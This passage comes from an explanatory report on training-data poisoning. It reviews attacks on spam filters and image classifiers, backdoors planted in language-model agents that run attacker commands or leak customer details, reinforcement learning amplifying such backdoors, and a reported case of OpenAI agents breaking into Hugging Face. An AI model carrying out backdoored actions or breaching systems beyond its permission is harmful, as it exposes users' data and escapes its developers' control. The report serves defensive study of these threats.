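The agencies also want developers to protect user feedback as carefully as other training data, to ask suppliers for a formal statement that their data contain no known poison, and to stop a training run if the database fails its integrity check. They suggest that a sudden change in a model's performance points to an attack and a gradual one to ordinary changes in its input. That rule would miss a backdoor, which leaves ordinary performance unchanged, and an attacker who adds poison slowly.

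The guidance has no specific advice on simulators or training tasks. The most relevant recent example for those is OpenAI, which tightened its research network after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, in July 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would separate riskier work from the internet and remove vulnerable shared services. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

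OpenAI took these steps mainly to stop its models from escaping, but cutting the internet connection also makes it harder for outsiders to reach the training process. An attacker can no longer change a live web page while an agent in training is visiting it, but pages, tasks and software that OpenAI copied beforehand can still contain poison.

### An example inventory

Brightwell, a fictional online shop that sells kitchen appliances, wants an AI agent to handle customer service. It trains a small language model on 2 million crawled pages, then fine-tunes it on 4,000 traces from a supplier, whose 20 workers recorded another agent dealing with customer requests. Finally, it trains the agent by reinforcement learning in a simulated shop. Brightwell first listed three places where an outsider could reach this process: the crawl, the traces and the simulator. The list grew to eight when its engineers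 asked who could write to each part.

| Input | Outsiders who can write to it | When access ends | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pages in the crawl | Anyone who can publish a website | Date of the crawl | Injection |
| Existing pages in the crawl | Commenters, site owners and buyers of expired domains | Date of the crawl | Modification |
| The 4,000 traces | The supplier and its 20 workers | Delivery | Injection or modification |
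| Websites the recorded agent visited | Site owners and anyone who can post there | Date of the recording | Environment manipulation |
| The simulator's code | Authors of the free software it uses | Last software update | Environment manipulation |
| Product reviews shown in the simulator | Any customer of the real shop | Last time Brightwell copies the reviews | Environment manipulation |
| Practice tasks, such as refund requests | The company that writes them | Delivery of the last batch | Environment manipulation |
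| The checker that scores refunds | The same company | Last update to the checker | Environment manipulation |

Brightwell should examine the traces first. If each worker recorded 200 of them, one dishonest worker controls 5% of the fine-tuning data, while someone who got 200 pages into the crawl would control only 0.01% of the crawl. Brightwell should ask the supplier which worker recorded each trace and which websites the agent visited, because it can't reliably infer either from the traces.

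The product reviews are the easiest entry point to overlook, because Brightwell's engineers wrote most of the simulator and think of it as their own. But they copied its product listings from the real shop, including the customer reviews. The simulator fetches new reviews every night, so a customer could post one today and the agent would read it in training tomorrow. Brightwell can keep new reviews out by making a single copy of the listings before training starts. It would then have to check the reviews in that copy only once.

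## How injected records mislead a classifier

An attacker who can add records to a training set must still choose what they contain. The model is trained on the injected and clean records together, so injected records that simply contradict the rest of the data may have little effect. Between 2008 and 2018, researchers found four ways around this problem, and later studies have retested most of them.

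### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

In the earlier example, a saboteur turned a spam filter against a single word, "invoice". In the 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker can instead put a whole dictionary in one junk email. They attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the filter would learn from every attack email as spam. The attacker's aim was to make so much legitimate mail look like spam that the user would switch the filter off.

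SpamBayes gives each word w a raw spam score:

P(w) = u / (u + v)

Here u is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word, and v is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. The filter then pulls the score towards a starting value x, most strongly for words it has rarely seen:

f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets how much weight the starting value gets.

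Suppose the training data holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, x is 0.5 and s is 1. "Meeting" appears in 50 spam and 450 legitimate emails, which gives it a score of 0.10. "Quorum" appears in 10 legitimate emails and no spam, so its score is 0.05. An attacker then sends 101 spam emails that contain both words. After the filter trains on them, the score for "meeting" rises to 0.25, but the score for "quorum" rises to 0.90 because it had appeared in only 10 emails before the attack.

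SpamBayes scores a message from 0 to 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 of the message's most telling words. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9 and as "unsure" in between. Adding a word to the attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers a message's score. The best attack email therefore contains every word that might appear in the victim's legitimate mail. Huang and colleagues described in 2011 the trade-off an attacker faces if the email has to be short. The scores of rare words are the easiest to shift, but few future messages will contain those words.

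Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of real emails. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, an early online discussion system, did more damage than an English dictionary of 98,568 words, because it included slang and common misspellings. They also tested a "focused" attack, which aims to block one particular message. A company bidding for a contract, for example, could send the customer spam full of rival companies' names and products, so that the filter blocks the rivals' bids.

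| Attack | Attack emails | Clean training emails | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet word list | 101 | 10,000 | 36% of legitimate emails misclassified |
| Focused, with half of the target's words guessed | 100 | 5,000 | 32% of targets misclassified |
| Focused, with 30% of the target's words guessed | 300 | 5,000 | 60% of targets put in a different category |

Counting emails understates the size of the dictionary attack because each one is very long. The Usenet attack used 204 emails, or 2% of the messages, but they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Measured in words, the poisoning rate was about 86%, and an operator who checked message lengths would have noticed the attack.

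The paper also reports tests of two defences. One trained small filters with and without each new email and rejected any email that made them much less accurate. It caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test, but it could not detect the focused attack, which harms only a message that hasn't arrived yet. The other defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure".

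### Searching for the most damaging record

SpamBayes is easy to attack because it scores each word separately. Most classifiers combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so an attacker can't tell by looking which record would do the most harm. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) turned the search for that record into an optimisation problem.

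A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them. Only the records at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side affect where the boundary goes. Biggio and colleagues wanted to find the one extra record that would put it in the worst place. Their problem has two levels:

- Outer level: choose x_c to maximise L(D_val, w\*)
- Inner level: w\* is the w that minimises the training loss on D + (x_c, y_c)

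In the inner level, the victim trains on the clean data D plus the attacker's record, which has contents x_c and label y_c, and ends up with parameters w\*. In the outer level, the attacker chooses x_c to make those parameters do badly on D_val, a separate set of correctly labelled records. The levels depend on each other because changing x_c changes the model the victim ends up with.

The attacker measures the damage with the hinge loss, which sums max(0, 1 − y f(x)) over the records in D_val, where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the model's output. A record adds nothing if the model classifies it correctly with a margin of at least 1. Below that margin, it adds more as the output moves further toward the wrong label.

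Biggio and colleagues derived a formula for how the boundary shifts when the added record changes slightly, because trying every possible record would take far too long. The attacker copies a real record and gives the copy the wrong label. The attacker then uses the formula to find the small change to the record that would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, updates the model and repeats until the loss stops rising. This method, called gradient ascent, may not find the most damaging record, because it can stop where every small change lowers the loss but a large one would raise it.

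The researchers tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with only 100 training images. In their example runs, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Most of the damage came from adjusting the mislabelled image, which did much less harm beforehand. By the end, the 7 labelled "1" had begun to look like a 1.

Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the training data, and could choose the false label. They called knowledge of the training data unrealistic in general, but suggested that an attacker could use similar data instead. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey, describes this as the usual approach when the attacker doesn't know the target model's internals, and reports that attacks developed on a substitute model often work on the real one. Choosing the false label is harder, because someone other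 than the attacker often labels the records.

A result from 100 images also may not hold for larger data sets. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* found that larger training sets seem harder to poison, even when the attacker controls the same share of the data.

### Feature collision

The two-level formula can also describe a targeted attack, in which the attacker looks for records that make the trained model give one chosen input a chosen wrong label (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*). This is hard to solve directly for a neural network because testing each candidate means training the network again. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presented a shortcut that also removed the need for false labels.

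An image classifier of this kind converts each image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer draws boundaries between the classes according to those features. Two images can look quite different to a person and still have almost the same features. The attack, called feature collision, searches for such an image:

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The target t is the image the attacker wants the model to misclassify, and the base b is an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants the model to choose. The function f gives an image's features. The first term makes the poison p resemble the target in its features, while the second keeps its pixels close to those of the base. The number β sets the balance between the two terms.

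Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish and the base is a photograph of a dog. The poison still looks like the dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog". But its features nearly match those of the fish. The training algorithm has to move the boundary to classify the poison as "dog", and the fish usually ends up on the same side. The photograph of the fish isn't in the training data, so no training example directly corrects the mistake.

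Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a pretrained network, retraining only its last layer. They used 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poison image. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and reduced overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The attacker needed to know the network's weights and the exact target image, but not the training data. The researchers warned against expecting 100% success in general, because their last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 images to fit, so it could fit almost any data.

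The base images came from outside the training set, so this was data injection. An attacker who submits an altered copy of a public image is also injecting data, as long as the original stays in the data set.

A single poison failed when the researchers retrained every layer. The network adjusted its earlier layers until the poison's features resembled those of its own class again, while the target's features stayed in place. To prevent this, the researchers made 50 poisons, each from a different base image, and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This made the poisons harder to separate from the target, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs.

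Later researchers found that the attack depends heavily on such details. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first reproduced the original conditions, then changed them:

| Conditions | Success rate of feature collision |
|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 92% |
| Training images randomly flipped and cropped, a standard practice | 51% |
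| Target image mirrored when the model is used | 7% |
| Common benchmark, fixed features known to the attacker | 22% |
| Common benchmark, fixed features from a different architecture | 7% |
| Common benchmark, network trained from scratch | 1.33% |

In the benchmark, 1% of the training images were poisons, and the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 levels out of 255. The original method had no such limit, and one of its supposedly normal pictures of a cat was unrecognisable.

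The attack gets weaker on a different architecture because another network computes different features, so the two images no longer match. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes a partial remedy, which is to design each poison against several networks at once. Training from scratch is harder still for the attacker, because the features don't exist until the poisons have helped to shape them. In a newer attack, gradient matching, the attacker designs poisons to push the network's weights toward misclassifying the target, rather than to make features collide. It succeeded 26% of the time against networks trained from scratch in the same benchmark.

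Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the target image. Xu and colleagues measured how consistently clean models recognised each test image during training. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the least consistently recognised images, but only 1.2% of the most consistently recognised ones. An attacker who needs a particular image misclassified may therefore have much worse odds than one who can choose an easy target.

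Both teams replaced clean images with altered copies, so neither retest was pure data injection. Replacing records is easier for the attacker than adding them, as Xu and colleagues also note, so success rates for injection alone may be even lower.

### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the first published backdoor, the stamped patch mentioned earlier. They stamped the patch onto copies of some training images, gave the copies false labels and added them to the data. The original images stayed in place, so the attack was data injection.

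Their first test used handwritten digits. The trained network gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 99.9% of stamped images, for every pair of true and false digits. Its error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor. The attack still worked when stamped copies made up 10% of the training data.

Clean accuracy holds because the network can fit both sets of images if it learns that the stamp matters. A stamped 7 labelled "8" contradicts the clean 7s only if the network ignores the stamp. The researchers found evidence that their digit classifier had learned to detect the stamp, as some of its first-layer filters responded specifically to it.

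Gu and colleagues then trained a detector of American traffic signs to read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. With each of three different stickers, it misread between 90% and 94% of the stop signs this way. It also misread a real stop sign near their office after they put a sticky note on it. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary detector. But with one of the stickers, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a buyer might have noticed by testing each type of sign separately.

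This attacker had more power than someone who can only add data. Gu and colleagues studied the case where a customer outsources training, so the attacker ran the whole process and could change its settings. In some of the digit tests, the researchers had to change these settings before the network would learn the backdoor.

More recent work suggests that an attacker often does not need this control. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) stamped and relabelled images for three simpler types of classifier, using the same training settings for clean and poisoned data. With 5% of 8,000 images poisoned, the backdoor worked on at least 96.67% of stamped test images. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points at poisoning rates of up to 20%. This was data modification, because they altered existing images instead of adding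 copies. They did not test rates below 5%.

False labels make the backdoor much easier to plant. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels. They succeeded 86% and 69% of the time under conditions close to those of the original experiments, but neither succeeded more than 10% of the time in the common benchmark.

### Competing with the clean data

Training minimises the total loss over all records, so each record pulls the model towards parameters that lower the loss on that record. The model settles where these pulls cancel out. To hold it at parameters that training on the clean data alone would move it away from, the injected records must exert a combined pull equal and opposite to that of the clean records.

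Xu and colleagues use this idea to estimate the smallest poisoning rate that could produce a given error. They find a nearby set of parameters that would cause the error, then calculate how strongly the clean data would pull the model away from those parameters. The stronger the pull, the more poison the attacker needs. The estimate is a minimum, so reaching it does not guarantee that the attack will succeed.

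More poison can't always make up for a difficult target. When Xu and colleagues used gradient matching on the ten hardest images, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. On the ten easiest images, the attack succeeded 70% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

An attacker therefore does best where little clean data counteracts the injected records. "Quorum" was easier to shift than "meeting" because few legitimate emails contained it. A backdoor trigger is an extreme case, since the attacker can choose a mark that appears in no clean image.

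The attacks also require different knowledge, which affects how well they survive a change of model:

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Labels on the added records | Effect of retraining or changing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack | The victim's language, or some words of the target email | Correct | Retraining on the same mail restores the damage |
| Optimised record | The learning algorithm, and the training data or something similar | False | The record may be less harmful to a different model |
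| Feature collision | The network's features and the exact target image | Correct | Often fails on a different architecture or when training from scratch |
| BadNets | How to put the trigger on future inputs | False | Different types of model can learn the same trigger |

Retraining from scratch is a poor general defence if the poisoned records stay in the data. It disrupts feature-collision attacks, which rely on one network's features, but a new model can learn a BadNets trigger just as the old one did.

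Retraining on clean data works better, although retraining only part of a network may not be enough. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic sign detector on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. In a similar model with no backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

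## How poisoned documents and traces affect language models

Language models train on far more clean data than spam filters or image classifiers do. This makes them harder to poison if the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data. But if a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, the extra data gives no protection, and it may help the attacker because it comes from more places.

### A near-constant number of documents

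In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for Olmo 3 would be up to 5.9 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

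The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 texts with and without the trigger. They then compared the continuations by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough for a reader to notice.

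The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The extra clean data used to train larger models might have diluted the poison, but larger models can also learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden this effect. To check, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of data. The number of poisoned documents still determined the result, probably because clean documents don't contain the trigger, just as the clean images in BadNets lacked the stamp.

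The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update.

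Fine-tuning gave similar results. Using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the researchers planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the size of the data set and k is the number of poisoned examples:

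success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Each extra poisoned example shrinks the outer exponent by 10%, which pushes the success rate towards 1. According to the formula, a data set of 100,000 examples needs only about five more poisoned examples than one of 1,000 for any given success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas would also fit. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, made a bigger difference. Reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

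### A backdoor that runs commands

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch did not go through the later training stages that produce an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests whether a more dangerous backdoor can survive those stages. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, which carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

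They tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The table gives the results for the more effective kind of poison, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, after all training.

| Model size | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
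|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The any-of-32 figures count a prompt as a success if the malicious command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. This is a reasonable measure of the danger from an agent that meets the trigger many times, but the single-attempt rate better measures the danger from one encounter.

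Some prompts were also much more likely than others to set off the backdoor. In one of the 1.7-billion-parameter runs, 25.7% of single attempts with the file path produced the command. If the chance had been the same for every prompt, nearly all prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but no more than 83.5% did in any run at that size.

All these figures are averages of three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file path, the any-of-32 rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

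Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On shell tasks without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned data, so blocking a list of known paths would not stop it.

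### Why stated rules outlasted sample dialogues

The researchers wrote the poison as demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations were sample conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations were prose, such as technical notes and forum answers, that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as fact.

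Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agents, the any-of-32 rate for the file path was 92.7% with declarations and 3.2% with demonstrations. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that poisoned demonstrations teach a model a way of replying, which later training on thousands of clean conversations can overwrite. Poisoned declarations instead teach it a false belief about which command a situation calls for. The agent can still act on this belief after clean fine-tuning, because that training teaches it how to use its tools without ever contradicting the belief.

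Because the declarations were prose, they also did not depend on a conversation format. Developers mark the turns of a conversation with special symbols, and an outsider doesn't know which ones a future agent will use. The demonstrations used 32 public formats, none of which matched the finished agent's.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Some of the gap may also come from variety, since the declarations came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in only 20. Whatever the cause, a filter that removes suspicious chat transcripts from web data would miss the declarations, which were the more effective poison.

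### Converting rates into documents and tokens

Poisoning 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset requires 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The paper estimates a 0.13% chance of success per page, so someone posting comments on random web pages would have to try about 385 million of them to place 500,000 documents.

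The researchers also tested lower rates on the 4-billion-parameter model, using declarations and the rare string. With one training run at each rate, they found:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

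At the lowest poisoning rate, the attack used slightly more poisoned text than the 420,000 tokens with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish, but it produced the malicious command only about once in 1,400 attempts. The amount of poison an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour they want and on the training that follows.

The main experiment can't show whether the success rate depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the training data. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. Because both the number and the percentage were constant, the higher success rate in larger models is an effect of model size.

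In some additional runs, larger models were trained on more clean data. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the any-of-32 rate was 0.6% for the smallest model (trained on 15 billion tokens), 20.8% for the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% for the largest (100 billion). Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their percentage of the training data explains this pattern. Each figure comes from a single run, so much of the variation may be chance.

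With 250 documents, the backdoor did not appear in finished agents of any size. But those documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. Document counts are therefore hard to compare unless researchers also report the documents' length.

Souly and colleagues give strong evidence that even a tiny percentage of poisoned training data may be harmful. But their figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and is not a general threshold.

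### Poisoned traces

Traces that an attacker supplies for fine-tuning are mixed with much less clean data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this attack on customer-service agents for a simulated shop. They also studied poisoning through doctored web pages and tools. For this test, they added poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones. In each poisoned trace, the agent saw the trigger in a tool's output and then sent the customer's details to the attacker. The researchers measured the share of test tasks in which the trained agent did the same.

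| Poisoned traces | Number relative to the clean traces | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |

The attack almost never worked with 80 poisoned traces but almost always worked with 100. A developer who tested 80 and saw a success rate of 1% might wrongly conclude that a few more would do little harm. Each worker who recorded traces for Brightwell, the fictional shop, supplied 200, twice the number at which the attack almost always worked.

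Agents trained to browse the web learned from 45,000 examples, each a single step rather than a whole conversation. The attack worked only with at least 225 poisoned examples (0.5%), and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. Compared with the shop, the minimum number was almost three times as high, but the minimum percentage was only a quarter as high. The two data sets are too different for this comparison to show whether number or percentage is the better measure.

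With 200 poisoned traces, the shop attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of its tasks before fine-tuning, 35.4% after training on the poisoned data and 41.7% after training on clean data alone. A developer with only the poisoned data would see a clear improvement and have no reason to suspect a problem.

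The wording of the trigger also affected how often the attack worked. In the web-browsing test, at a poisoning rate of 5%, a passage of natural English worked 98.2% of the time, while random-looking codes of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Rare strings were also weaker triggers than file paths in the command-line agents, but the file paths had the added advantage of appearing in requests to set up software, where downloading a program is plausible. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks.

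### What later clean training does

Training on clean data after the poison can remove a backdoor, leave it in place or make it stronger:

| Study | Clean training after the poison | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning against the hidden behaviour | Success fell to almost 0% in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning | Success rose from 30.2% to 92.0% in fine-tuning, then stayed about the same |
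| Boisvert and colleagues | Fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples | Success stayed above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on 200 tasks | Success stayed at about 99.7% |

Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Fine-tuning against the behaviour itself worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, they taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Pythia needed 2,000 examples, while 100 were enough to bring the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. Developers can only do this for behaviour they already want to prevent, such as helping with dangerous requests, and few would think to train against an unknown command that appears alongside an ordinary file path.

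In the command-line agents, fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor work more often. For the file-path backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model, the any-of-32 rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then changed little after preference tuning (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The pretrained model often failed to produce the command because it had not yet learned the agent's conversation format. Testing a model straight after pretraining can therefore badly underestimate a backdoor. Reinforcement learning reduced the rate for the rare-string backdoor from 13.8% to 10.5%, but this change is small compared with the differences between runs.

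Boisvert and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on clean data would remove a backdoor from a model obtained from an outside supplier. They used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, mostly of general tool use, to fine-tune a shop agent poisoned at a rate of 50%. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They fine-tuned a web agent poisoned at 25% with a clean version of its original training data, and the attack succeeded every time. The learning rate for the shop agent's clean training was a tenth of the one used to plant the backdoor. Both backdoors were also unusually strong, so the results don't show that a weaker one would survive equally well.

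Reinforcement learning on clean shop tasks raised the agent's task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but left the backdoor intact. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so there was no leaking for the training to correct. Even if the trigger had appeared, leaking the customer's details would not have lowered the reward, which depended only on completing the task.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can also turn a barely detectable backdoor into a common behaviour. The researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would occasionally send a user's question to the attacker's server. After fine-tuning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning with clean questions and an honest checker.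 The rate rose to between 40% and 98% on the training questions, depending on the model and run.

The server returned correct answers, so asking it earned the model more reward than working alone. Both this study and the shop experiment used group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose three unaided attempts are wrong and score 0, while a fourth uses the server's answer and scores 1. The average is 0.25, so the fourth attempt is 0.75 above average, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to ask the server again. If all four attempts had been right, none would have been above average. The attack therefore works best on questions that the model often gets wrong.

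In one run on Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that used the server rose from 2% to 97%, while accuracy rose from 44% to 97%. A developer watching only the accuracy would think the model was learning to solve the problems.

Lai and colleagues also tested a version in which the model queried the server only when a trigger was present. This version took 30 poisoned examples for Qwen3-8B and 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On new questions with the trigger, the rate at which Qwen3-8B queried the server rose from about 1% to 30%. Without the trigger, it stayed at zero. The version without a trigger needed far more poisoned examples, probably because the poisoning had to overcome the model's tendency to answer directly for every question.

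The attack works only if the model can reach the attacker's server during training and the server gives better answers than the model would. The backdoor must also be strong enough before reinforcement learning begins. After fine-tuning at a lower poisoning rate of 2%, the same reinforcement learning did not amplify it. The attacker does not modify the developer's training tasks, but once the model starts querying the server, the server's replies become part of the model's training environment.

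Reinforcement learning thus strengthens a planted behaviour that earns extra reward and has little effect on one that never comes up in training. Lai and colleagues expect it to also suppress behaviour that lowers the reward, but they did not test this. If tests find no planted behaviour before reinforcement learning, the final model may still be unsafe.

### Goals other than backdoors

Injected examples can also bias a model without any trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that makes a model use a word or kind of word chosen by the attacker when it does one type of task, such as writing poems. They fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones.

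An output counted as a success if it contained the chosen word, or any word from the chosen category. On the poem task, the success rate averaged 38.8% across all versions of the attack, and 11 models each exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. On other tasks, the chosen words appeared in fewer than 0.5% of outputs on average, so a developer would have to test the targeted task to notice the attack.

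When each poisoned example mentioned a fixed word five times, the attack succeeded 57.7% of the time, compared with 26.0% when each example mentioned it once. Some models also learned a whole category, such as years. In one test, the poison contained only seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average. Searching the training data for a single suspicious word could miss this kind of attack. Attacks that targeted a category worked poorly for people's names, because the models mostly repeated the few names in the poison.

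Model size was only weakly related to attack success in these tests, unlike in the tests of command-line agents. The training method seemed to matter more. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison. But they used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and Souly and colleagues found that higher learning rates make poison more effective. Full fine-tuning does not always protect a model either. Boisvert and colleagues used it in the shop experiment, and the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

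Lai and colleagues produced lasting biases by having the attacker's server add extra content to its correct answers. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B copied the extra content along with the answer and was rewarded for both. The rate at which it mentioned one brand of 3D printer rose from 7% to 68% on questions it had not seen in training. In another run, the share of its programs with a planted security flaw rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers it wrote without the server. The brand attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy the advertisement but still learned to send users' questions to the attacker.

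## How altered labels and inputs mislead a classifier

An attacker who alters existing records needs more access than one who injects new ones, but also removes some of the clean data that would counteract the poison. Someone who breaks into the developer's storage can change anything, but most other attackers control only part of a record. An annotator can usually change only the labels, the buyer of an expired domain can replace pictures but not their captions, and an author can alter a picture before anyone collects it.

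An ordinary user account sometimes gives an attacker control over labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shared spam filter that learns from its users' feedback. It also mentions PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that prompts users to check its classifications.

### Flipping labels

Label flipping changes the labels of training records without changing the inputs. Most early experiments attacked support vector machines, which leave as wide a gap as possible between two classes. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov generated many possible sets of flips and kept the most damaging one. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), Xiao, Xiao and Eckert treated the choice of which labels to flip as an optimisation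 problem.

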